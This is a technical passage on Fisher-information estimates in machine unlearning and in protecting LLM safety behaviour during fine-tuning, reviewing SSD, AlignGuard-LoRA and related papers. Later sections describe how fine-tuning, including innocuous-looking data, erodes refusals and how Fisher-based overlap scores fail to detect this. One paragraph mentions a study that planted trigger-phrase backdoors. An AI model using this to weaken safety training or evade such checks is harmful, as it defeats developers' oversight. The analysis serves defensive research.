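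They justify the score by saying that the Fisher diagonal equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum. But in a later paper, they explain that in practice such methods square the gradients of the loss at the known labels, which gives the empirical Fisher.

Using the full training set in place of the retain set limits how large the importance ratio can get. Foster and colleagues argue that the two sets give nearly identical importance values because the forget set is small. This is least accurate for weights specialised to the forget set, which the method is meant to find. If the forget set makes up a share $f$ of the data, it contributes at least $f F_{f,i}$ to $F_{D,i}$, so the ratio $F_{f,i}/F_{D,i}$ cannot exceed $1/f$. When the forget set is a twentieth of the data, the ratio is at most 20, and a threshold of 10 selects only weights that are at least 19 times as important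 to the forget set as to the retain set.

### A ratio that depends on how well the model fits

Suppose a two-class model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the forget set and 0.99 on the retain set, and a weight affects the outputs equally strongly on examples from both. The forget set is too small to affect the average over all the data.

The empirical importance is the squared residual, which is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ on the forget set and $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ on the retain set. The ratio is 100, so SSD cuts the weight to 1% of its value. The true Fisher is $0.9\times0.1 = 0.09$ on the forget set and $0.99\times0.01 = 0.0099$ on the retain set, a ratio of about 9.1. This is below the threshold of 10, so SSD leaves the weight unchanged. With the empirical Fisher, SSD nearly deletes a weight that matters just as much for the retain set, only because the model is less confident on the forget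 examples.

The opposite error occurs if the model has memorised the forget set. Let the probability of the right label be 0.999 on the forget set and 0.99 on the retain set, and take a weight with 20 times as much effect on the forget outputs. This is the kind of specialised weight that SSD should find, but its empirical importance on the forget set is almost zero:

| Weight | True ratio | SSD with the true Fisher | Empirical ratio | SSD with the empirical Fisher |
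|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effect on both sets, forget set less well fitted | 9.1 | Left alone | 100 | Cut to 1% |
| 20 times the effect on a memorised forget set | 40 | Cut to 2.5% | 4 | Left alone |

If $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the right label on the forget and retain sets, the two ratios differ by a simple factor:

$$\text{empirical ratio} = \text{true ratio}\times\frac{(1-p_f)/p_f}{(1-p_r)/p_r} .$$

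The factor is 11 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second. It is 1 if the model fits both sets equally well, even if the model is overconfident. Since both sets usually come from the same training data, much of the empirical Fisher's error may cancel in the ratio. This gives SSD some protection that elastic weight consolidation lacks.

A developer could correct a constant factor by tuning. In the first case, a threshold of 110 and a dampening constant of 11 would reproduce the edits made with the true Fisher. But the factor changes with each deletion request, and in a real dataset it differs between weights, because each weight affects a different mix of well-fitted and badly fitted examples.

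Memorised records are often the ones people most want deleted, but the true Fisher only partly helps with them. With the probabilities in the second case, a weight would need about 10 times as much effect on the forget outputs to cross the threshold with the true Fisher, and about 32 times as much with the empirical Fisher. If the score measured only the squared effect on the output, the weight would need about 3.2 times as much.

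Golatkar, Achille and Soatto had a similar problem with a later unlearning method. In theory, the method should use the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, but it worked better when they replaced this term with the identity matrix. They suggest the term may give the wrong curvature when the softmax saturates, meaning that the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead selects the weights with the largest diagonal entries in the Hessian. This avoids the empirical Fisher's substitution, but the Hessian also shrinks where a classifier is confident and correct.

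### Dampening without labels

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replaced the Fisher in SSD with the score from Memory Aware Synapses, which measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output and needs no labels. The rest of the algorithm is the same. They tested both versions on image classifiers, using accuracy and a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. When a ResNet-18 network had to forget one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero with either version in all four cases below. The table gives accuracy on the other classes:

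| Forgotten class | Before unlearning (%) | Retrained (%) | SSD with Fisher (%) | Loss-free SSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 76.39 | 72.89 | 76.08 | 76.36 |
| Mushroom | 76.28 | 72.90 | 75.59 | 76.28 |
| Rocket | 76.27 | 72.83 | 74.54 | 75.67 |
| Sea | 76.23 | 72.83 | 73.56 | 75.43 |

The loss-free version did slightly better here. On a vision transformer, the Fisher version left 36.89% accuracy on the lamp class, while the loss-free version left 0%. The two were usually close for the other classes. The Fisher version also failed seriously once with ResNet-18, when forgetting the class "baby" reduced accuracy on the remaining classes to 44.05%, compared with 73.10% for a retrained model.

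These results suggest that dampening does not need a faithful estimate of curvature. We cannot tell from them what the labels contribute, because the loss-free score also drops the softmax and the loss, and averages absolute gradients instead of squared ones. The last change matters when both versions use a threshold of 10. A weight with five times as much effect on the forget set has a ratio of about 25 with squared gradients and 5 with absolute ones, so only the squared version would shrink it. The loss-free version may have preserved more accuracy because it changed fewer weights.

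It also worked across a wide range of thresholds. For the rocket class, every tested threshold from 5 to 25 removed the class and kept accuracy on the other classes between 74.7% and 76.1%. A threshold of 1 cut accuracy on the other classes to 16.87%, and at a threshold of 50 the model still classified rockets with 71.88% accuracy.

### What 75 trained models reveal

The comparison in the table used one trained model for all these deletions. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained 75 models per dataset, differing only in random seed, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model. They also found that the reference code for SSD averages each batch's gradients before squaring them, so they tested a corrected version with the same threshold and dampening constant.

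The standard deviations below are in percentage points. They are the square roots of the average variances that Lanyon and colleagues report for forgetting whole classes:

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSD with Fisher, original code | 0.4 | 12.7 |
| SSD with Fisher, corrected code | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Loss-free SSD, original code | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Loss-free SSD, corrected code | 0.0 | 0.2 |

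With the original code, the Fisher version's retain accuracy varied by far more than the 0.3 to 1.9 points separating the two versions in the earlier table, so another trained model could easily have changed the size of those differences. The loss-free version was much more stable, which is better evidence in its favour than its small lead on a single model.

Lanyon and colleagues say that their correction makes the methods more stable across training seeds. This is true of retain accuracy, but the Fisher version's forget accuracy became far less stable. They estimate that measuring its average to within an interval two points wide would take about 1,750 trained models.

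The likely reason is that the batching error inflates the ratio. Batching shrinks importance values much less where the average gradient is not zero, as may happen on a forget set drawn from one class. Suppose a weight's gradients have variance 1 on both sets, with mean 0 on the full data and mean 1 on the forget set. Squaring each example's gradient separately gives importance values of 1 and 2, a ratio of 2. Squaring the average gradient of each batch of 64 instead gives $1/64$ and $1+1/64$, a ratio of 65, so a threshold of 10 selects this weight only because of the batching error.

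With correct importance values, fewer weights would cross the old threshold, so some models would keep part of the class being unlearned. Lanyon and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected version needs retuning, which they did not do. So in this code, how the gradients were squared changed the outcome a great deal, and no one had yet tested the choice of labels.

### Gradient size or squared gradients?

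Unlearning in language models often uses task arithmetic. A developer fine-tunes the original model on the forget set alone, records how each weight changes, and subtracts these changes from the model that should forget. This can also damage what the model should keep. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the change to each weight by a number between 0 and 1. If $g_{f,i}$ and $g_{r,i}$ are the weight's gradients on the forget and retain sets, this number is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

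$$w_i = \frac{|g_{f,i}|^{\tau}}{|g_{f,i}|^{\tau}+|g_{r,i}|^{\tau}} .$$

The version with $\tau=1$ is called the gradient version, and the one with $\tau=2$ the Fisher version. If the forget gradient is three times the retain gradient, the gradient version gives 0.75 and the Fisher version gives 0.9. Squaring therefore makes a sharper distinction between the weights to change and those to keep.

They tested both on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. The results below are averages over forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of the data with a one-billion-parameter model. Forget quality compares the model with one trained only on the retain set, and 0 is best. Recall is the share of an answer that the model can complete after reading its beginning:

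| Method | Forget quality | Recall on forget set | Recall on retain set | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task arithmetic | −6.17 | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 |
| Weighted by gradient size | −0.69 | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 |
| Weighted by squared gradients | −0.87 | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 |
| Trained only on the retain set | 0.00 | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 |

Both kinds of weighting worked much better than plain task arithmetic. Weighting by squared gradients preserved slightly more of what the model was meant to keep, while weighting by gradient size led to slightly better forgetting. The pattern was the same in a three-billion-parameter model.

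But both versions start from the same average gradients, so the comparison tests only the exponent, not the Fisher, despite the name. Cai and colleagues average the gradient over the whole forget or retain set before squaring it, which is the batching error with a single batch. Examples that pull a weight in opposite directions cancel, so a weight can seem unimportant even if every example depends on it.

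They also compute the gradients on the original model, which has not yet learned the forget set. This should avoid the near-zero residuals that memorised data produces. But in their experiments, using the fine-tuned model instead made almost no difference.

### A control for Fisher weighting

Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative control in *FIRM*. They study federated unlearning, where several clients hold data that a central server cannot see. Each client trains a small set of changes to a shared language model and sends them to the server, along with the diagonal of its empirical Fisher as a measure of each parameter's importance. The server normalises these importance values and keeps only the largest 10% in each weight matrix. It then averages the forget changes and the retain changes separately, weighting each client's change to a parameter by that client's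 importance value for it, and adds the two averages. An optional last step shrinks changes to parameters that are important to the retain clients.

They used FIRM to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from a seven-billion-parameter model, and measured how much general knowledge remained. Because stronger forgetting usually removes more general knowledge, they tried 17 update strengths for FIRM, without its optional step, and 33 for a uniform average of the clients' changes. They compared the best general-knowledge scores across the range of forgetting that both methods reached. FIRM led by an average of 1.27 percentage points for biology and 2.33 for cybersecurity, measured as a range-normalised area.

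Shah and colleagues credit this lead to the combined design, because the uniform average also changed every weight instead of a selected 10%. In a separate control, they kept the selected weights and overall size of change the same but replaced the Fisher weighting with equal weighting. At one matched setting, accuracy on biology questions was 42.97% for both versions, while general knowledge accuracy was 49.76% with Fisher weighting and 49.94% without it. Neither version was consistently better across settings.

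The exact importance values therefore seem to matter little once the server has chosen which weights to change. The control does not show whether the Fisher is a good way to choose them, because both versions used it for the selection. Choosing a random 10%, or the 10% with the largest changes, might have worked just as well. Shah and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with different seeds. They acknowledge that their protection for the retain clients depends on how well the empirical Fisher represents curvature.

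Unlearning methods can also adjust how strongly they unlearn each example instead of each weight. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) planted false answers that appeared when a prompt contained certain trigger phrases, then used influence estimates to weight the examples during unlearning. The planted answers appeared less often than after a Fisher-based method, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute this result to the labels used to compute the Fisher.

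None of these experiments changes only the labels used in the Fisher, and a search found no unlearning study that does. The worked example shows that the labels can decide whether a weight survives selection by ratio, but the size of this effect in a trained network is unknown.

### Low accuracy on the forget set

Accuracy on the forget set is easy to lower without removing any knowledge. A developer can stop a classifier from predicting "rocket" by lowering the score for that class in the final layer, but the earlier layers would still recognise rockets. Golatkar includes a similar baseline, "Hiding", which replaces the final-layer weights of the forgotten class with random numbers. Damaging the whole model also lowers accuracy on the forget set. At a threshold of 1, the loss-free version removed the rocket class completely, along with most of the model's ability to classify anything else.

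Zero accuracy on the forgotten data is often the wrong target. In one test, Foster and colleagues removed lamps from a broader class of electrical devices. A ResNet-18 retrained without lamps still put 22.95% of them in the right broad class, because it had learned from the other devices. The Fisher version of SSD reduced that accuracy to 0%, and the loss-free version reduced it to 7.29%. Ranking the methods by low accuracy would favor the Fisher version, although its result was further from retraining. Excessive forgetting can also reveal what the developer removed, because the model makes conspicuous mistakes on those examples.

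Comparing outputs with those of a retrained model is a better test, but it can also mislead. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) retrained 502 models with known examples left out and checked whether a membership inference attack could detect each deletion. For 7.8% of the examples, the attack succeeded only when it used internal activations beyond those fed into the final layer.

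Conversely, a test that responds strongly to the loss of either of two records can indicate that both were deleted when only one was. Luo and colleagues therefore built a simple task with pairs of colours and shapes, for which they knew the correct result of each individual deletion. Of the 20 baselines they tested, only retraining from scratch could delete every pair on request.

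## Can the Fisher locate the weights that keep a model safe?

Several methods for protecting safety training use a Fisher matrix to find weights to leave alone, whereas unlearning methods use one to find weights to change. These protection methods rely on the assumption that a model's refusals depend on a small set of sensitive weights or directions (fixed combinations of changes to many weights). If so, a developer could find this set and protect it before fine-tuning the model on other data. A Fisher matrix can identify directions in which small changes alter a model's answers to safety prompts, but there is much less evidence that these directions are specific to safety or that protecting them is enough to keep a model safe.

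Part of the evidence that safety is localised comes from experiments that deliberately damage a model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. Some weights therefore matter far more to refusals than others. The remaining 97% can still matter, because fine-tuning can change all of them at once.

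### Penalising the leading directions

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, turned the idea into a defence. Their method modifies low-rank fine-tuning, also called LoRA, in which the weight change $\Delta W$ is the product of two thin matrices. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Compute an empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ from a few hundred examples.
2. Keep the leading directions that account for 80% of its trace.
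3. Split $\Delta W$ into $\Delta W_A$, the part that lies in those directions, and $\Delta W_T$, the rest.
4. Fine-tune on the new task while penalising both parts.

The full training objective is

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A\lVert \tilde F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\rVert^2 + \lambda_T\lVert M^{1/2}\Delta W_T\rVert^2 + \text{collision penalties},$$

where $M$ is an optional weighting matrix and the collision penalties discourage overlap between the two parts. The $\lambda_A$ term is a relative of the EWC penalty that acts on directions instead of single weights.

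To test the method, Das and colleagues assembled 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. A Llama 3 model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts before it was trained to summarise text, 71.4% after training with ordinary LoRA and 92.3% after training with AlignGuard-LoRA. Scores on language tasks hardly fell. Das and colleagues describe this as a 50% reduction in drift, their term for the loss of safe behaviour, although by these figures the refusal rate did not fall at all with AlignGuard-LoRA.

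The researchers then removed parts of the method and measured how much the drift increased:

| Part removed | Increase in drift |
|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 17.2% |
| All collision penalties | 14.8% |
| Geodesic collision penalty only | 11.4% |
| Split into $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$ | 22% |

The third row is a reason to doubt the others. The geodesic penalty is the squared cosine between $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$. Step 3 makes them perpendicular, so the penalty is always zero and removing it should change nothing. If the code follows the equations, the 11.4% must come from something else, such as random variation between training runs. The same source of error could account for much of the 17.2% attributed to the Fisher penalty.

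Even a reliable increase would not show that the Fisher chose the right directions. Removing a penalty lets the weights move further, and a penalty on randomly chosen directions might have limited that movement just as much.

Das and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They moved the weights along individual Fisher directions and found that refusals fell most along the directions with the largest values. However, a step in a very sensitive direction might damage other skills too.

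### Which data should the matrix come from?

The paper describes the data for its Fisher in two ways. The main text uses the loss on the new task, while an appendix refers to "alignment-sensitive tokens". The two choices would protect different weights.

On data for a task the model has not yet learned, the average gradient $\nabla L$ is not zero, and the empirical Fisher contains the term $\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$. Suppose the individual gradients have a variance of 0.01 in each of 100 directions, and their average has length 0.5 along one of them. The empirical Fisher is then 0.26 in that direction and 0.01 in each of the others. Its leading direction is the one in which training on the new task first moves the weights, so a penalty weighted by this matrix mainly slows learning. The penalty may preserve refusals only because the model changes less. Drawing the labels from the model would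 remove the $\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$ term.

The average gradient should be small on refusals that the model has already learned, so the empirical Fisher gives the least weight to the refusals that the model predicts most confidently. The near-constant task scores suggest that the penalty did not slow learning much, but they do not show which data the experiments used.

### A path that bends towards sensitive directions

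Knowing which weights matter for safety might still not protect a model if fine-tuning moves the weights in unexpected ways. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* starts from the puzzle that fine-tuning on an unrelated task often affects safety, though it should almost never do so if safety depends on only a few directions. In a model with a billion weights, a random update has on average only a millionth of its squared length in any given set of 1,000 directions.

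The paper's explanation has three conditions. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions, the gradient of the new task is at first almost perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them. If $g$ is the initial gradient of the new task and $H$ the Hessian of its loss, the weights after a short training time $t$ have moved by about

$$-t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H g .$$

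The first term may miss the sensitive directions while the second does not.

For example, suppose a model has a task weight $u$ and a safety weight $s$, both starting at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is $-u-us$. At first, the gradient with respect to $s$ is zero, so training changes only $u$. As $u$ grows, the gradient with respect to $s$ becomes $-u$, which pushes $s$ upwards. After a short time $t$, $u$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $t^2/2$. If moving $s$ reduces safety by $50s^2$, the reduction is about $12.5\,t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

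The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's general proof has a gap. It bounds the damage from below by a term of order $t^4$ minus an error of order $t^3$. For short times the error term is larger (at $t=0.1$, $t^3$ is ten times $t^4$), so the bound can be negative and does not establish the paper's claim that the damage is inevitable.

The theorem also describes fine-tuning without any protection. If a defence removes the sensitive component from every update, the weights cannot drift along the sensitive directions while those stay fixed, whatever the curvature of the loss. Checking only that the first gradient looks harmless does not provide this protection. The defence can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate during training or if the map missed some of them.

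### One Fisher in the theory, another in the experiments

The theory in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* uses the true Fisher and assumes that the model's distribution of answers equals a reference distribution of safe ones. In the experiments, the researchers instead took gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and answers labelled for safety. They treated each weight matrix separately and compressed its gradients to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. Nothing in the paper indicates that the tested models wrote these answers, and the researchers call the resulting Fisher matrix "empirical" in an appendix.

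If the model's answers follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, as the theory assumes, the recorded answers can replace answers sampled from the model. But an off-the-shelf chatbot is unlikely to match another source's wording so closely. When it doesn't, the matrix partly measures how improbable the recorded text is under the model.

A second appendix relaxes the assumption, requiring only that the safety loss rise at least as fast as the true Fisher predicts, apart from a small error. The weaker assumption still rules out any small change to the weights that would, to first order, make the reference answers more likely. It also does not cover the empirical Fisher, so the mismatch remains.

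In the experiments, most of the matrix's trace lies in a few directions with large eigenvalues. The researchers take this as confirmation that safety is sensitive to only a few directions. But some of this pattern would appear in any model, because 100 completions can span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions if each contributes one gradient.

The steep decline within those 100 dimensions is more informative, but surprising answers could produce it too. Suppose five surprising completions have gradients ten times as long as the other 95. They contribute 500 of the total 595 units of squared length, so five or fewer directions hold 84% of the trace. A true Fisher might also be concentrated in a few directions, but this experiment cannot show that.

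### What the overlap score measures

The paper uses the matrix to estimate how much a fine-tuning run has damaged safety. If $\delta$ is the change in the weights and $g_n$ the gradient on safe completion $n$, its overlap score is, before compression,

$$\delta^\top \tilde F\,\delta = \frac1N\sum_n \big(g_n^\top\delta\big)^2 .$$

This score is roughly the average squared change in the log-probability of the recorded answers, so it is the same whether the log-probability rises or falls. If one run raises the log-probability of every safe answer by 2 and another lowers it by 1, their scores are about 4 and 1, and the run that made safe answers more likely looks more dangerous. The true Fisher has the same limitation, since it measures how much the model's answers change, not whether they become more harmful.

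The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Another model then rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful):

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
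| Random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected instructions (Alpaca Top 100) | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

LLaMA's score stayed level after LoRA fine-tuning on dialogue summaries or mathematics, contrary to the paper's claim that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

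After full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the harmful datasets from the ordinary ones. Bad medical and risky financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful answers, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, a set of 100 instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they weaken refusals without looking harmful. Fine-tuning on them made both models considerably more harmful, but their overlap was not clearly higher than that of the ordinary datasets.

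Qwen's result for mathematics also fits the score poorly. The paper counts mathematics among the ordinary datasets with low overlap, but the mathematics data raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, much closer to the 3.78 for risky financial advice than to the 2.15 for dialogue summaries. The score may partly reflect the type of data rather than the harm it causes.

Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm in either model, even though LLaMA's harmfulness varied widely, from 1.10 to 4.89.

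### Why the score may have failed

For Alpaca Top 100, the researchers suggest that the random projection added noise, or that the data is more varied than the single-topic datasets. The noise could be substantial, because compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers each typically changes their inner product by about 1/64 of the product of their lengths. That error is larger than the inner product itself if the cosine between a weight change and a gradient is below about 0.016.

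In a matrix with four million weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.0005. A weight change could therefore align with the safety gradients many times better than chance and still be hard to distinguish from noise. The score would then mainly reflect the lengths of the two vectors. It might still correlate with harm, because larger changes to a model tend to do more damage, but that correlation would not show that the Fisher had found safety directions.

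The researchers offer two explanations for the LoRA results. LoRA may introduce new leading directions into the weights, so that a Fisher computed before fine-tuning no longer describes the model well. It may also make the weights' path during fine-tuning bend more, which their score does not model. The second explanation is less convincing because the score uses the weights' final displacement, which already includes any bending along the way. The score could still be wrong if the weights moved so far that a quadratic approximation no longer applied.

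Another possible explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that the labels came from the dataset instead of the model. Unlikely completions dominate the empirical Fisher, so a weight change that affects the model's usual refusals but not the dataset's unusual phrases would receive a low score. A researcher could test this by recomputing the score with the model's own answers while keeping the prompts, projection and weight changes the same.

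The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but calculating it requires the weight changes, which exist only after fine-tuning. At that point a developer can also test the model's refusals directly. The score would be most useful for deciding when to test further, for example on types of prompt the standard test does not cover.

### Are the sensitive directions specific to safety?

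A weight can affect refusals because it affects almost everything the model writes. Suppose one weight has an importance of 5 on safety prompts and 5 on ordinary text, and another has 1 on safety prompts and 0.01 on ordinary text. A ranking based only on safety prompts places the first weight higher, although the second is far more specific to safety. Freezing the first might preserve refusals but make a new task harder to learn.

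Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version, then found the leading directions of the difference. They fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in those directions. As controls, they used random selections from the same set of directions, and directions from a random matrix.

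Harmful fine-tuning and mathematics fine-tuning each put about the same share of their weight change's squared length into the leading directions as into random ones. If the leading directions encoded safety, harmful fine-tuning should have used them more than mathematics did. Ponkshe and colleagues report that changes along the leading directions improved mathematics more, and also increased harmfulness more, than equally large changes along random directions. The model therefore seems to be sensitive to the leading directions in general.

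Some of the differences were small. With 75% of the directions kept, the one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a five-point scale with the leading directions, and 3.55 and 3.56 with the two controls. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.90 with the leading directions, and 1.92 and 1.83 with the controls. Any two sets that each contain 75% of the directions overlap heavily, which would make a real difference harder to see.

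In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tested the directions as a defence. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the leading directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but mathematics accuracy fell faster.

They also found that the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with those from mathematics than with those from the original alignment training. The pattern was similar in individual layers, and no layer separated safety from general learning.

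Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how far safety training had moved the weights, whereas a Fisher ranks them by how strongly a small movement affects the output. The rankings can differ because training may move the weights only slightly in a very sensitive direction. Their results therefore do not directly refute a Fisher map, but they do show why a high score on safety prompts is insufficient evidence that a direction is specific to safety. The studies by Das and colleagues and in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* need the same comparison with ordinary skills.

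### Single weights or combinations of weights?

Localisation also depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. Suppose a refusal depends only on the sum of 100 weights. Each weight matters equally, and freezing ten of them leaves the other 90 free to change the sum. If we instead describe the weights by their sum and 99 differences, freezing the sum alone protects the refusal completely. A diagonal Fisher computed on the original weights would not identify the sum as the quantity to freeze.

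Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, tested this idea on a safety-trained Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. They ranked weights by the absolute size of their gradients on harmful prompts paired with refusals, froze the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on a new task. The figures are averages over four kinds of attack, and lower is safer:

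| What they froze during fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.84 |
| 10% of the original weights | 33.95 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.44 |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.43 |
| 10% of the coefficients in the new description | 14.67 |

Freezing 10% of the coefficients in the new description protected the model more than freezing 50% of the original weights. Safety-relevant information was apparently spread over many weights but concentrated in fewer combinations of them. The table has no results for freezing a random 10% of the weights or the 10% with the largest values, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right weights and how much from letting fewer of them move.

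For the new description, Kim and colleagues recorded the inputs to each layer on the safety examples and used the main directions of those inputs as axes. These are the directions of K-FAC's input factor, so they do not fade when a model has learned its refusals perfectly. The choice of examples still matters because the layers take in the text of the recorded refusals.

The second step does use loss gradients at the recorded answers. It averages their absolute values instead of their squares, which reduces the bias towards poorly learned refusals but does not remove it. The experiment supports protecting combinations of weights, but it did not test whether a true or an empirical Fisher would find better combinations.

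### What a safety argument can claim

A developer might cite a map of sensitive weights in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If the map comes from a true Fisher, the developer could claim that small weight changes along certain directions have the largest effect on the model's answers to the prompts used. If it comes from an empirical Fisher, the developer could claim this only about the probability of the recorded answers. Either claim applies only to one version of the model and to changes small enough for the approximation to hold.

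Neither matrix shows that the remaining directions are safe to change. A low score may mean that the prompts did not use the weight, that the model was very confident, or that only larger changes to the weight matter, so relying on a low score is dangerous. For example, the overlap for Alpaca Top 100 was similar to that of ordinary data, but full fine-tuning on it raised LLaMA's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70.

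A developer who has protected the mapped directions can report that as a precaution. But before claiming that the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, the developer has to test its answers, including on kinds of request that were not used to make the map. This testing is needed even when the overlap score is low, and a high score is a reason to do more of it.

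## How should the Fisher be computed and its effect tested?

Computing the true Fisher need not take longer than computing the empirical one, because a program can draw each label from the model's predictions instead of reading it from the dataset. Drawing labels this way adds noise, which is worst for confident models, but some methods reduce it with little extra computation. To find out whether the choice of labels matters for a particular safety tool, a developer has to run the tool with both matrices and keep everything else the same.

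### What each method costs

The main cost is the backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient. The table gives the number of passes for the diagonal of the matrix, with $N$ examples, $C$ possible labels and batches of $B$ examples:

| Method | Backward passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average over labels | $N \times C$ | Cost |
| One sampled label per example | $N$ | Noise when the model is confident |
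| Sampled labels, one gradient per batch | $N/B$ | Further noise from combining examples |
| Random signs, one gradient per batch | $N/B$ | Noise from the signs |
| Empirical Fisher | $N$ | Wrong unless the model is calibrated |

The exact method computes a gradient for every possible label, squares it and weights it by the model's probability for that label. This takes 10,000 backward passes for 1,000 images and ten classes, and 100 million for 1,000 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 100,000.

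With two classes, the exact method is fast enough to use. In van de Ven's experiments on Split CIFAR-10, using it on all the images added 345 seconds to a training run that took 627 seconds without a penalty. The sampled and empirical versions each added 190 seconds, and the exact method on 500 images per task added only 41 seconds.

### Sampled labels in code

The following pseudocode computes the diagonal with one sampled label per example:

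```
total = 0
for x, y in examples:                    # one example at a time, not a batch
    logits = model(x)
    label = draw_from(softmax(logits))   # label = y gives the empirical Fisher
    loss = cross_entropy(logits, label)
    g = gradient(loss, weights)
    total = total + g * g                # square each gradient before adding
fisher = total / number_of_examples
```

The program never uses the dataset's label `y`. If a programmer replaces the random draw with `y`, the code still runs but returns the empirical Fisher. Using the model's most probable label is also wrong. If a two-class model gives one class a probability of 0.99, this method always returns 0.0001, while the correct average is 0.0099.

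If `x` is a batch, `g` is normally the average gradient of its examples, and squaring `g` gives the batched version. With sampled labels, multiplying the square by the batch size corrects the result on average. *Sophia* (2023), which introduces an optimiser for language models, uses this correction because only the average gradient is easy to get from standard software.

In a language model, the program can keep the recorded text as context and draw a token from the model's predictions at every position. One forward pass gives all these predictions. Alternatively, the model can write complete replies, which then serve as both context and labels. The first method measures sensitivity on the recorded replies and the second on the model's own replies, so they can rank weights differently.

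Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), data augmentation and batch normalisation can also distort the result by making the matrix change from one calculation to the next. Their software can check for this by calculating the loss, its gradient and a matrix product twice and comparing the results. A developer should also give a smaller final batch the correct weight.

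### How many draws does a confident model need?

When a two-class model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99, 99 draws in 100 return that label and contribute 0.0001. The remaining draw contributes 0.9801. Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, derives the variance of a single draw:

$$p(1-p)\big(1-4p(1-p)\big) .$$

At $p = 0.99$ this is 0.0095, so the standard deviation is 0.0975, nearly ten times the value being estimated. Dividing the variance by the square of the true value gives about 97. Since averaging $n$ draws divides this by $n$, a relative error of 10%, meaning a standard deviation of a tenth of the true value, takes 97/0.01, or about 9,700 draws:

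| Probability of the preferred label | True Fisher | Relative error of one draw | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 267% | 711 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 985% | 9,701 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 3,158% | 99,700 |

With 500 draws at a probability of 0.99, the relative error is 44%. With 128 draws, the number of images per task in Wiest's test of elastic weight consolidation, it would be 87%. Both figures assume that every example depends equally on the weight. A language model provides many more draws because each token counts as a separate draw. But if a weight affects only the first word of a refusal, 500 prompts still provide only 500 useful draws for that weight.

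A program can remove much of this noise with two backward passes per token. It computes one gradient for the model's preferred token and one for a token drawn from all the others, then weights their squares by 0.99 and 0.01. The result is exact for two classes, and for a larger vocabulary the only remaining noise comes from sampling among the other tokens.

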